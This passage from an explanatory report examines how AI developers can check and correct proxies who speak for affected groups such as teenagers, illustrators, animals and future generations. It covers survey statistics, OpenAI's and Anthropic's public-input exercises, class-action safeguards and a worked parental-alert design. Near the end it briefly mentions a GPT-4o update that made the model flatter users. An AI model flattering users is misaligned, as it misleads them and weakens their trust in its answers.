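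*PPI++* (2023) refines this method by giving proxy answers less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.62, so the estimate becomes 34 + 0.62 × (40 − 42), or 32.8%, with a margin of 3.5 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for planning such a study. The share of direct answers that a developer can do without is about the square of the correlation between proxy and direct answers. The correlation here is 0.67, so the refined method would need direct answers from only about 220 teenagers to match the precision of surveying 400 without proxies.

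The guarantee in *PPI++* that its intervals "always improve" on direct answers alone holds only for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method has to estimate the proxy's weight from the same few direct answers, and with a weak proxy, the error in that weight adds more error to the result than the proxy removes. For data that follow a bell curve, the proxy helps only if its correlation with the direct answers exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of direct answers. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested correlated at about 0.20 with the people they copied, so a developer would need more than 27 direct answers before the twins helped at all. Even with hundreds, the twins would reduce the number of interviews needed by only about 4%.

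Gains on real surveys have been modest too. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, predicting answers from the kind of facts a census records. For estimating averages, models trained on survey data made the samples as informative as samples about 7% to 12% larger, and language models helped less. A developer could therefore interview slightly fewer people but would still need to conduct interviews.

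The correction also requires that the paired replies be a random draw from the same source as the large set, and that the teenagers be a fair sample of those affected. If only enthusiasts volunteer, the method will give a precise estimate only of enthusiasts' views. The proxies must also not have learned from the paired set. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that a model trained on the same answers used to check it will seem more accurate than it is. The same would be true of reviewers who had seen the teenagers' answers during their training.

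Both margins apply only if the 400 answers come from different teenagers. If 20 teenagers judged 20 replies each, and answers from the same teenager had a correlation of only 0.05, the 400 answers would be worth about 205 independent ones. The margin for the direct answers would grow from 4.6 points to about 6.5.

### Cheaper warning signs

Audits take time and money, so developers may first look at signs that are quicker and cheaper to collect. These signs can suggest where to audit, but none of them measures divergence.

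When a proxy discloses a conflict of interest, the developer learns that the proxy has a motive to slant its advice, but not how much the advice is slanted. As in the helpline example, the developer can't correct for the motive just by discounting the advice. Disclosure also misses honest mistakes, like those of patients' relatives, and protectiveness, which can lead an adult to overrule teenagers without gaining anything from it.

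Complaints come from people who noticed a problem, knew where to write and thought it worth the trouble. Suppose a rule misrepresents 100 of 1,000 adults and 300 of 1,000 teenagers. If one in five of the misrepresented adults complains but only one in fifty of the misrepresented teenagers does, the developer will receive 20 complaints from adults and 6 from teenagers, and may fix the wrong problem. People are also more likely to complain about harms they can see. A teenager notices when a chatbot refuses to answer her, but may be pleased with one that is making her dependent on it. Complaints are more useful for spotting sudden changes, because a jump in complaints the day after an update is probably related to the update.

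Opting out requires action, so the number of people who do it depends heavily on the default and on how hard it is to leave. Few owners left the *Bartz* settlement, for example, but leaving meant having to sue. A platform could learn more by varying the default. Suppose it includes a random half of its users in AI training unless they object, and 3% object. It excludes the other half unless they agree, and 20% agree. If people act only on what they really want, between 20% and 97% of users are willing to be included. The other 77% would accept either default without doing anything, and the platform would have to ask them directly to learn what they want.

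The most useful low-effort check is to ask a proxy whom it consulted. An association that claims to speak for illustrators should be able to say how many it asked, how it chose them, what it asked, how many disagreed, and whether it consulted them before or after settling its position. A proxy that can't answer may still be right, but the developer has no reason to assume its view represents anyone else's. This check mostly catches coverage errors, so the developer should also see the question's wording and the results, in case the question was loaded or the recommendation departs from the answers.

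Developers could apply this check to their own data. Narayanan examined 13 collections of human ratings used to validate AI judges, and found that few such collections let anyone compare how two identifiable groups of people rated the same items. Without that information, a company that says its model "agrees with humans" can't tell which groups of people the model agrees with.

Silence is weak evidence that a proxy represents someone accurately. The Habermolt users who never revised what their agents said for them, for example, may have been satisfied or may not have been paying attention. Silence is stronger evidence when people have seen what a proxy said, can object with one click and expect the objection to change something. Even then, the simplest way to interpret it is to run a small audit, asking 100 randomly chosen silent people whether they agree with what their proxy said.

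### People who cannot be asked

An audit needs direct answers, and infants, animals and people not yet born can't give them. There are several partial substitutes.

One way to check a proxy is to ask people who used to be in the affected party's position. A ten-year-old can say whether she minds that a talking toy recorded her when she was two, and a patient who has recovered can say what he would have wanted while unconscious. But the ten-year-old doesn't remember being two, and she is judging with interests she didn't have then. If the toy did her no harm, she may approve because she knows how things turned out. The children or patients who fared worst may have died or be unable to answer. The method doesn't work for animals, because no one who could answer has been in their position.

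Another way to detect divergence is to appoint rival proxies. Suppose a company is designing software to manage chicken barns and asks how much weight it should give to the birds' comfort relative to cost, on a scale from 0 to 100. A farmers' group says 20 and an animal charity says 60. Whatever the right answer is, at least one of them is off by at least 20 points. Disagreement between rivals therefore puts a lower limit on the larger error, and each rival has a reason to expose weak points in the other's case.

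If both groups had said 40, the company would have learned much less, because they could share a mistake. Observing the hens can settle some of the facts, such as which of two kinds of flooring they choose, and both groups would have to accept the result. But hens can't choose between barns they have never seen or say how much discomfort a cheaper egg is worth.

Researchers in a movement called Future Design ask participants to represent people not yet born by speaking as if they belonged to a later generation. SOIF's *The Promise of Future Design* describes these "imaginary future persons" as proxies who use role play and simulated negotiations to argue for that generation.

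According to *The impact of imaginary future generations*, Kamijo and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind. They put participants in groups of three, with each group standing for a different generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option and a sustainable one. Of the groups without a representative of future generations, 28% chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% of the groups with one.

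This is good evidence that giving someone the role can change a decision, but weaker evidence that the role-player's views match those of future people. In the game, the experimenters had defined which option was better for later generations, so the representative only had to argue for it. Real future people may disagree about what they want, as living people do. The comparison also does not show how much of the effect came from imagining the future. A fairer test of this would add groups in which one member had to argue for the sustainable option without pretending to be anyone else.

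The method is also an unlikely source of information about future people's wishes because it aims to change the participants. It is meant to strengthen what its founder, Tatsuyoshi Saijo, calls *futurability*, a capacity to feel good about putting later generations' wellbeing ahead of short-term gains. *What Do People Say When They Become “Future People”?*, by Hiromitsu, Kitakaji and colleagues, examines the arguments people make in this role. Such a study can show which considerations the role brings into a discussion, but no living participant knows whether people in 2080 would make the same arguments.

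A proxy's judgment can sometimes be checked later. A mother who lets a toy company use recordings of her baby could write down what she expects her daughter to think of this at age twelve, and a researcher could ask the girl at that age. With enough families, this would measure how well parents predict their children's later views. The results would come too late for those children, and would describe parents' judgment about toys no longer on sale. They would also be ambiguous, because a girl who grew up with a toy that recorded her may accept being recorded because she is used to it.

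## How can a process correct the divergence?

An audit may show that a developer's adult reviewers flag too many replies without showing what to change. The right change depends on whether the reviewers have a stake in the answer, misunderstand teenagers, or know only a few unrepresentative ones. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for the others.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

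| Cause of the gap | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy gains from one answer | Separate representatives, or recusal | More parties to negotiate with, or less expertise in the room |
| The proxy misreads people | Direct answers from those people | Time and money |
| The proxy hears from an unusual few | Recruiting the missing people, then weighting | Less precise results |
| Drafting changes the meaning | Ratification of the final text | Delay, and the risk of a "no" |

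A proxy should *recuse* itself, or step aside, from deciding any question on which its interests conflict with those of the people it represents. For example, a publisher can bargain over the total fee for an author's book, but the author needs a separate representative to argue for her share. A recused proxy can still supply facts, so a film studio could tell a developer how many scripts it holds without having a say in whether the writers consent.

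More information can help a disinterested proxy, though it won't remove a conflict of interest. If a panel of physicians sees a good survey of teenagers before making its recommendation, it no longer has to guess what they want. If it then recommends something other than what they want, everyone can see that it did so on purpose.

When a proxy hears from the wrong mix of people, the developer can recruit more people from the underrepresented groups or give more weight to the members of those groups who replied. Suppose 400 illustrators answer a survey on how strictly an image generator should treat imitation. 320 are established and 80 are new to the profession, although newcomers make up 60% of all illustrators. On average, established illustrators want strictness set at 50 out of 100 and newcomers want 80. The raw average is 56, while weighting each group by its true share gives 0.4 × 50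 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Each newcomer's answer now counts six times as much as an established illustrator's, so the 400 weighted replies give only about as much precision as 200 unweighted ones. Weighting also assumes that the newcomers who replied resemble those who didn't. If newcomers as a whole want only 40, the true average is 44, and weighting has moved the estimate further from it.

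### Ratifying the final rule

A process can consult the right people and still produce a rule they would reject. For example, a girl might tell an interviewer that a chatbot shouldn't tell her mother anything unless the girl might actually die. A researcher summarises this as support for alerts in emergencies. A lawyer then drafts a rule allowing alerts for "signs of acute distress", which could cover her crying over an exam. Nobody acted in bad faith, but the girl would have spotted the change at once if she had seen the draft.

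*Ratification* means asking the affected people to approve the final rule. The original participants can say whether it preserves what they meant, and a fresh sample of people who took no part can say whether they find it acceptable. Both groups need to see the rule applied to example conversations, because people who agree on the term "acute distress" may disagree about whether it covers the exam.

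A "yes" means only that people prefer the draft to whatever happens if they reject it. Suppose teenagers want a strictness of 30, and the current rule, which stays in force if they vote no, is 90. They would prefer anything between 30 and 90 to the current rule, so a developer could propose 85 and win. The vote is more informative if participants can amend the draft or put their own alternative on the ballot.

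### OpenAI's public input exercise

OpenAI has tried part of this process. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. It went like this:

1. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Each prompt came with four answers, three of them written to reflect different opinions and one from GPT-4o.
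2. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts. They ranked the four answers, explained their choices, scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote criteria of their own.
3. A reasoning model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.
4. Researchers and AI models looked at the largest disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec.
5. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt.

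Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret on its own. If it counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%, and the highest achievable score depends on how often participants agreed with one another. The ranker had been trained on human preference data, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's wording.

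OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

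One adopted change mostly clarified an existing rule on political writing. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician or party it concerns. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, reproduces the wording.

OpenAI held back on two larger changes. Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its earlier intentions, but deferred the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

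Both decisions are defensible. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a person who likes a tailored political message may not have considered what millions of such messages would do to an election. OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. It could have told participants about these risks and asked again, to test whether they had overlooked the risks or disagreed with OpenAI about them.

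OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the highest rules, which users can't override. That makes sense for rules on weapon-building instructions, but less sense for under-18 safeguards, which affect teenagers' daily conversations.

OpenAI acknowledges other limits. It admitted only people who could read English, although they could write their reasons in their own language. It also chose the prompts itself. Participants ranked answers without reviewing the Spec, and OpenAI did not show them its final proposals, so its interpretation "may not perfectly match their intent". Showing people draft rules was feasible. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes earlier pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules.

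### What OpenAI did next

In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers turned participants' criteria into rules for scoring chatbot answers. After cleaning, they had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They then asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts, but did not ask them about the rules.

A given person preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons, so they predicted the group's preferences much better than one person's. The criteria therefore captured some of what people wanted, both for newcomers and for the people who wrote them.

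The scoring rule also gives some individuals surprising influence. Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote her own criterion, only she rated it, because the study didn't show it to anyone else. If she gave it 10 out of 10, it would count as much as a ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2.

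Condensing the criteria can remove one side of an argument. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria included requests to discuss the effects on women and a request to stick to economics and avoid moral commentary. The condensed list of four includes an instruction to mention gender equality but omits the request to stick to economics. The researchers published both lists, so readers can see what was removed, but the people whose request was dropped had no vote on the condensed version.

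OpenAI's next major revision, on 29 October 2026, reorganised the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

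Broad values are easier to approve than detailed rules, but approval reveals less about what people want. A 15-year-old and her mother could both endorse "human agency" and "care". The daughter might think these values mean the chatbot should let her decide whom to tell, while her mother might think they mean someone should tell her parents. Ratifying the values would not resolve this disagreement.

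### Anthropic's public constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had 1,002 American adults write principles for a chatbot. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. It excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

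Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The organisers provided 21 starting statements. After they removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals from the participants' contributions, 275 statements remained.

To choose among these, the researchers grouped people who voted alike, which produced two opinion groups. They scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agreed:

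Score = (share of group A agreeing) × (share of group B agreeing)

Suppose group A contains 90% of participants. If 99% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement, it has 95% support overall but scores only 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the statement would fail. This scoring protects a minority that votes together on many questions, but it doesn't protect people with disabilities, for example, if their votes on other questions spread them evenly across both groups.

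The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution rather than on participants' views. The constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the top statements until they also had 95, to make training more likely to work. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Three people worked on the merging independently and resolved their differences by consensus, which guards against one person's bias but not against a shared misunderstanding. Participants had voted only on the original statements.

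Roughly half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well on mathematics and language tests, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

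This is good evidence that a developer can use public input without making its model less capable. It is weak evidence that the model did what participants wanted, because the researchers had no direct test of whether it followed its principles and didn't ask participants to judge the result. The model was also slightly less representative of Americans' political views, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

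Anthropic added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models in 2024. For the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, the company said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Their feedback may have improved the text, but experts and AI models are themselves proxies.

The organisers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" from the Polis vote because a constitution can't give a model the ability to report anything. They would probably have removed "The AI should tell my parents" for the same reason, so participants might never have voted on parental alerts. A developer that wants the public's view on such a question has to consult people about the whole product, including its alerts and default settings.

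### Safeguards from class actions

Courts have long let a few people settle a matter for thousands. American class-action law combines several safeguards in case these representatives fail the people they speak for.

| Safeguard | In a class action | For a chatbot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate representation | A judge checks whether the representatives' interests conflict with the class's | An outsider checks who gains from each answer |
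| Subclasses | Groups with opposed interests can get their own representatives and lawyers | Teenagers and parents each get their own |
| Notice | Members learn what the deal says before it binds them | Users see the draft in the app before it takes effect |
| Objection | Members can tell the judge why the deal is unfair | Affected people can object and get a public reply |
| Opt-out | In most suits for money, members can leave and keep their claims | Users can change a setting if this harms nobody else |
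| Court review | The judge must find the deal fair, reasonable and adequate | Someone independent of the developer approves the rule |

Subclasses matter most when class members seem to share the same interests. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a class formed to settle asbestos claims. Some members were already ill and wanted generous payments immediately. Others had been exposed but were still healthy, and needed the fund to last for decades. All of them wanted money from the same companies, but the Court held that the same representatives couldn't speak for both groups.

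Teenagers who use a chatbot may have similarly divided interests. An alert to parents might do little harm to a girl whose parents are supportive, but a great deal to a boy whose father is violent. A single youth panel would probably include several teenagers with supportive parents and leave out those with a violent parent.

The comparison is weakest on opting out. Leaving the *Bartz* settlement was hard, but those who stayed received money. A chatbot rule is more like a court order that changes how a company treats everyone, and American law usually gives class members no right to leave a case seeking such an order. People who can't escape a rule depend more on good representation and independent review, but no judge reviews a developer's rules unless the developer or a legislature appoints one.

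### Whose preferences should count

Subclasses ensure that each group is heard, but not how much each group's answer should matter. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose judging a model by how its choices affect each person's welfare once it is in use. They define a model's *impact* as

*ψ* = average over choices of [*α* × (*p* − ½)]

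Here *α* lists how two possible answers differ in features such as warmth and caution, and *p* is the probability that the model picks the first answer. Subtracting ½ from *p* compares the model with a coin toss. If *θ* lists how much a person values each feature, the model's effect on her welfare is *θ* · *ψ*, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

When there is only one choice, this reduces to (*p* − ½) × *v*, where *v* is how much better the first answer is for her than the second. Suppose the choice is whether to alert a parent about a teenager's sad conversation. Nine teenagers would each gain 1 from an alert, and a tenth, whose father is violent, would lose 6.

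- If the model always sends an alert, the nine gain 0.5 each and the tenth loses 3, for a total of +1.5. This is the highest total possible.
- If developers train the model on one consistent label from each teenager, it sends an alert 90% of the time, for a total of +1.2.
- If the tenth teenager would lose 12 instead of 6, the best total comes from never sending an alert. The labels are still nine to one, so the trained model still sends one 90% of the time, and the total falls to −1.2.

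The second and third results follow from a general finding about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a model trained on everyone's pooled labels has the same average impact as one that picks a random labeller for each question and answers as that person would. Someone who never labels anything therefore has no influence on the model, however much it affects her, and a labeller it would slightly annoy counts as much as one it would endanger.

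By this measure, the preferences that matter are those of everyone whose welfare changes, whether or not they use the product or work for the developer. A developer should therefore ask how a rule would affect each group before deciding whom to recruit.

A developer can also set a *welfare floor*, which no one may fall below. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the first example, a floor at the coin-toss level is equivalent to counting the tenth teenager 1.5 times, because 6 × 1.5 balances the other nine. A different constraint reduces the weight of people whose preferences would greatly reduce everyone else's welfare.

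The floor in this example produces an absurd policy of sending alerts at random. The better solution is to distinguish between the two kinds of home, so that helping the nine no longer requires hurting the tenth. By working out who is harmed, a developer can learn which distinction it has failed to make.

In an analysis of 2,387 annotators' preferences about chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that both standard training and maximising total welfare left some people worse off than random answers would. Setting a floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered the average, mainly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate. The dataset includes only annotators, so it can't show what happens to people who weren't asked.

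The approach requires someone to choose the weights and floors, but the mathematics doesn't determine who that should be. The approach also rewards exaggeration, since a teenager who reports a loss of 12 when the true loss is 6 can reverse the decision. Counting each person's vote equally removes the incentive to exaggerate but ignores how much each person stands to lose.

### Should a chatbot tell a parent?

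A developer can combine these remedies to decide whether a chatbot should tell a parent that a 15-year-old has sought emotional support. The developer should begin by listing who has a stake in the decision and asking each group only the questions that group is in a position to answer.

| Who | Possible conflict | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 15-year-olds | They may want to hide a real danger | What they would want in each situation |
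| Parents | They gain information, and a few are the danger | The same, plus a prediction of their own child's answer |
| Teenagers from unsafe homes | They may fear the consequences of speaking | What happened when an adult told their parents something |
| Clinicians | They may favour alerts to avoid blame | Which signs precede self-harm, and whether alerts stop teenagers from talking |
| The developer | It faces lawsuits, but may lose users if it sends alerts | What its software can detect, and how often it is wrong |

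The developer has a conflict of interest. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its teen product while facing several lawsuits over harm to young people. The developer should therefore supply facts and pay for the process, but let an independent organisation recruit participants and write the questions.

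That organisation should interview teenagers without their parents present. It will also need to recruit them in more than one way, since Pew, for example, reached teenagers only through a parent. Youth shelters and lawyers who represent children could help find teenagers from unsafe homes. These teenagers may be too few to influence an average, so they need their own representative, perhaps someone like a court-appointed guardian.

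Suppose the answers come out like this (the figures are invented):

| Situation | Teenagers who want an alert | Parents who want an alert |
|---|---|---|
| She is upset after a break-up | 15% | 60% |
| She has felt hopeless for weeks | 35% | 80% |
| She has a plan to end her life | 70% | 95% |

The two groups agree about the last situation and disagree about the others. A survey that pooled equal numbers from each group would have found that 57.5% wanted an alert in the second situation, which describes neither group.

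The organisation might then draft a three-part rule. After the break-up, the chatbot tells nobody, but offers to help her talk to an adult she trusts. If she has felt hopeless for weeks, it asks whether she would like an adult of her choice to know. If she has a plan to end her life, a trained person reviews the conversation and contacts a parent. If the parent may be a danger to her, the reviewer connects her with a crisis service instead. The chatbot explains all this before her first personal conversation.

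Teenagers and parents should ratify the draft separately, after seeing how it applies to the three situations. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error is about 5 points, so 58% approval would be enough to conclude that a majority approves, but 52% would not. Teenagers from unsafe homes should be able to send the third part back for redrafting even if everyone else approves, because a mistake there could harm them far more than anyone else.

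Before the vote, the developer needs to announce who will settle any disagreement between the groups. Normally, the teenager's own view should prevail where nothing suggests danger, and her safety should come first where her life is at risk. Weeks of hopelessness fall between these two cases, so an independent panel could decide how to handle them, publish its reasons and reconsider after a year. Its members might include a child psychiatrist and young adults who confided in chatbots at 15. The law would limit all of these choices, because California already requires some notifications.

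Finally, someone has to check that the product follows the rule. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, reports on tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of OpenAI's teen mode. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents without triggering any alerts. A family that had approved a rule about alerts would have relied on a protection that didn't work. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, notes that OpenAI also released its first report on teen use. Such a report is useful, but it can't replace tests by people the company doesn't control.

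### Cost, fatigue and capture

Paying 1,000 people $20 an hour for two hours costs $40,000, and ratification with a new sample doubles that. Recruiting and interviewing hard-to-reach teenagers would probably cost more. A large developer can afford this for a few important rules, but a small one may not be able to, and neither could do it for every rule about tone. It makes sense to reserve the full process for rules that users can't override and that could seriously harm someone.

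Waiting for a survey of affected people can be a bigger drawback than its price. OpenAI, for example, would have been foolish to wait for a vote before withdrawing the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A developer could make urgent rules provisional, so that they lapse on a set date unless the affected people have approved them.

Consultation also tires people out, especially members of small communities. If a developer ran 50 consultations a year with 1,000 teenagers each, in a country with 20 million teenagers, it would contact about one in 400 of them annually. If each consultation also needed 100 people from a community of 2,000, each member would receive an average of 2.5 requests a year, or 25 if ten developers did the same. Developers could reduce this burden by paying participants properly and by sharing results, as OpenAI did when it published its data.

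New representatives can also become proxies who need checking. A youth panel that meets at a company's offices every month may start to share the staff's view of what is realistic, especially if the company pays the members and decides who stays. Random selection and fixed terms make this less likely, but they also produce less experienced members, who depend more on staff to explain the choices. An independent adviser chosen by the panel could help, at further expense.

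### When the developer keeps the final say

The most serious objection is that a developer can do all this and then ignore the answer. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which businesses and users direct the model. In its 2025 exercise, participants likewise supplied preferences and staff decided what to do with them.

Developers have some good reasons to keep this power. They are legally responsible for their products, they may know about misuse that they can't safely describe to a panel, and a majority can vote for something that harms a minority. These reasons justify letting a developer refuse a proposal, but not without explanation. If the developer publishes what it declined and why, as OpenAI did with political content and erotica, outsiders can judge whether the reasons are about safety or the company's convenience.

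A developer could go further by giving up the final say on particular questions. It could promise to adopt whatever teenagers and parents both approve about ordinary emotional support, while keeping a veto over anything that endangers life. To make the promise credible, the developer could put it in a contract with an outside body that can publicize a breach or impose a penalty. Without such a commitment, participants are only giving advice, and the developer should tell them so before they begin.
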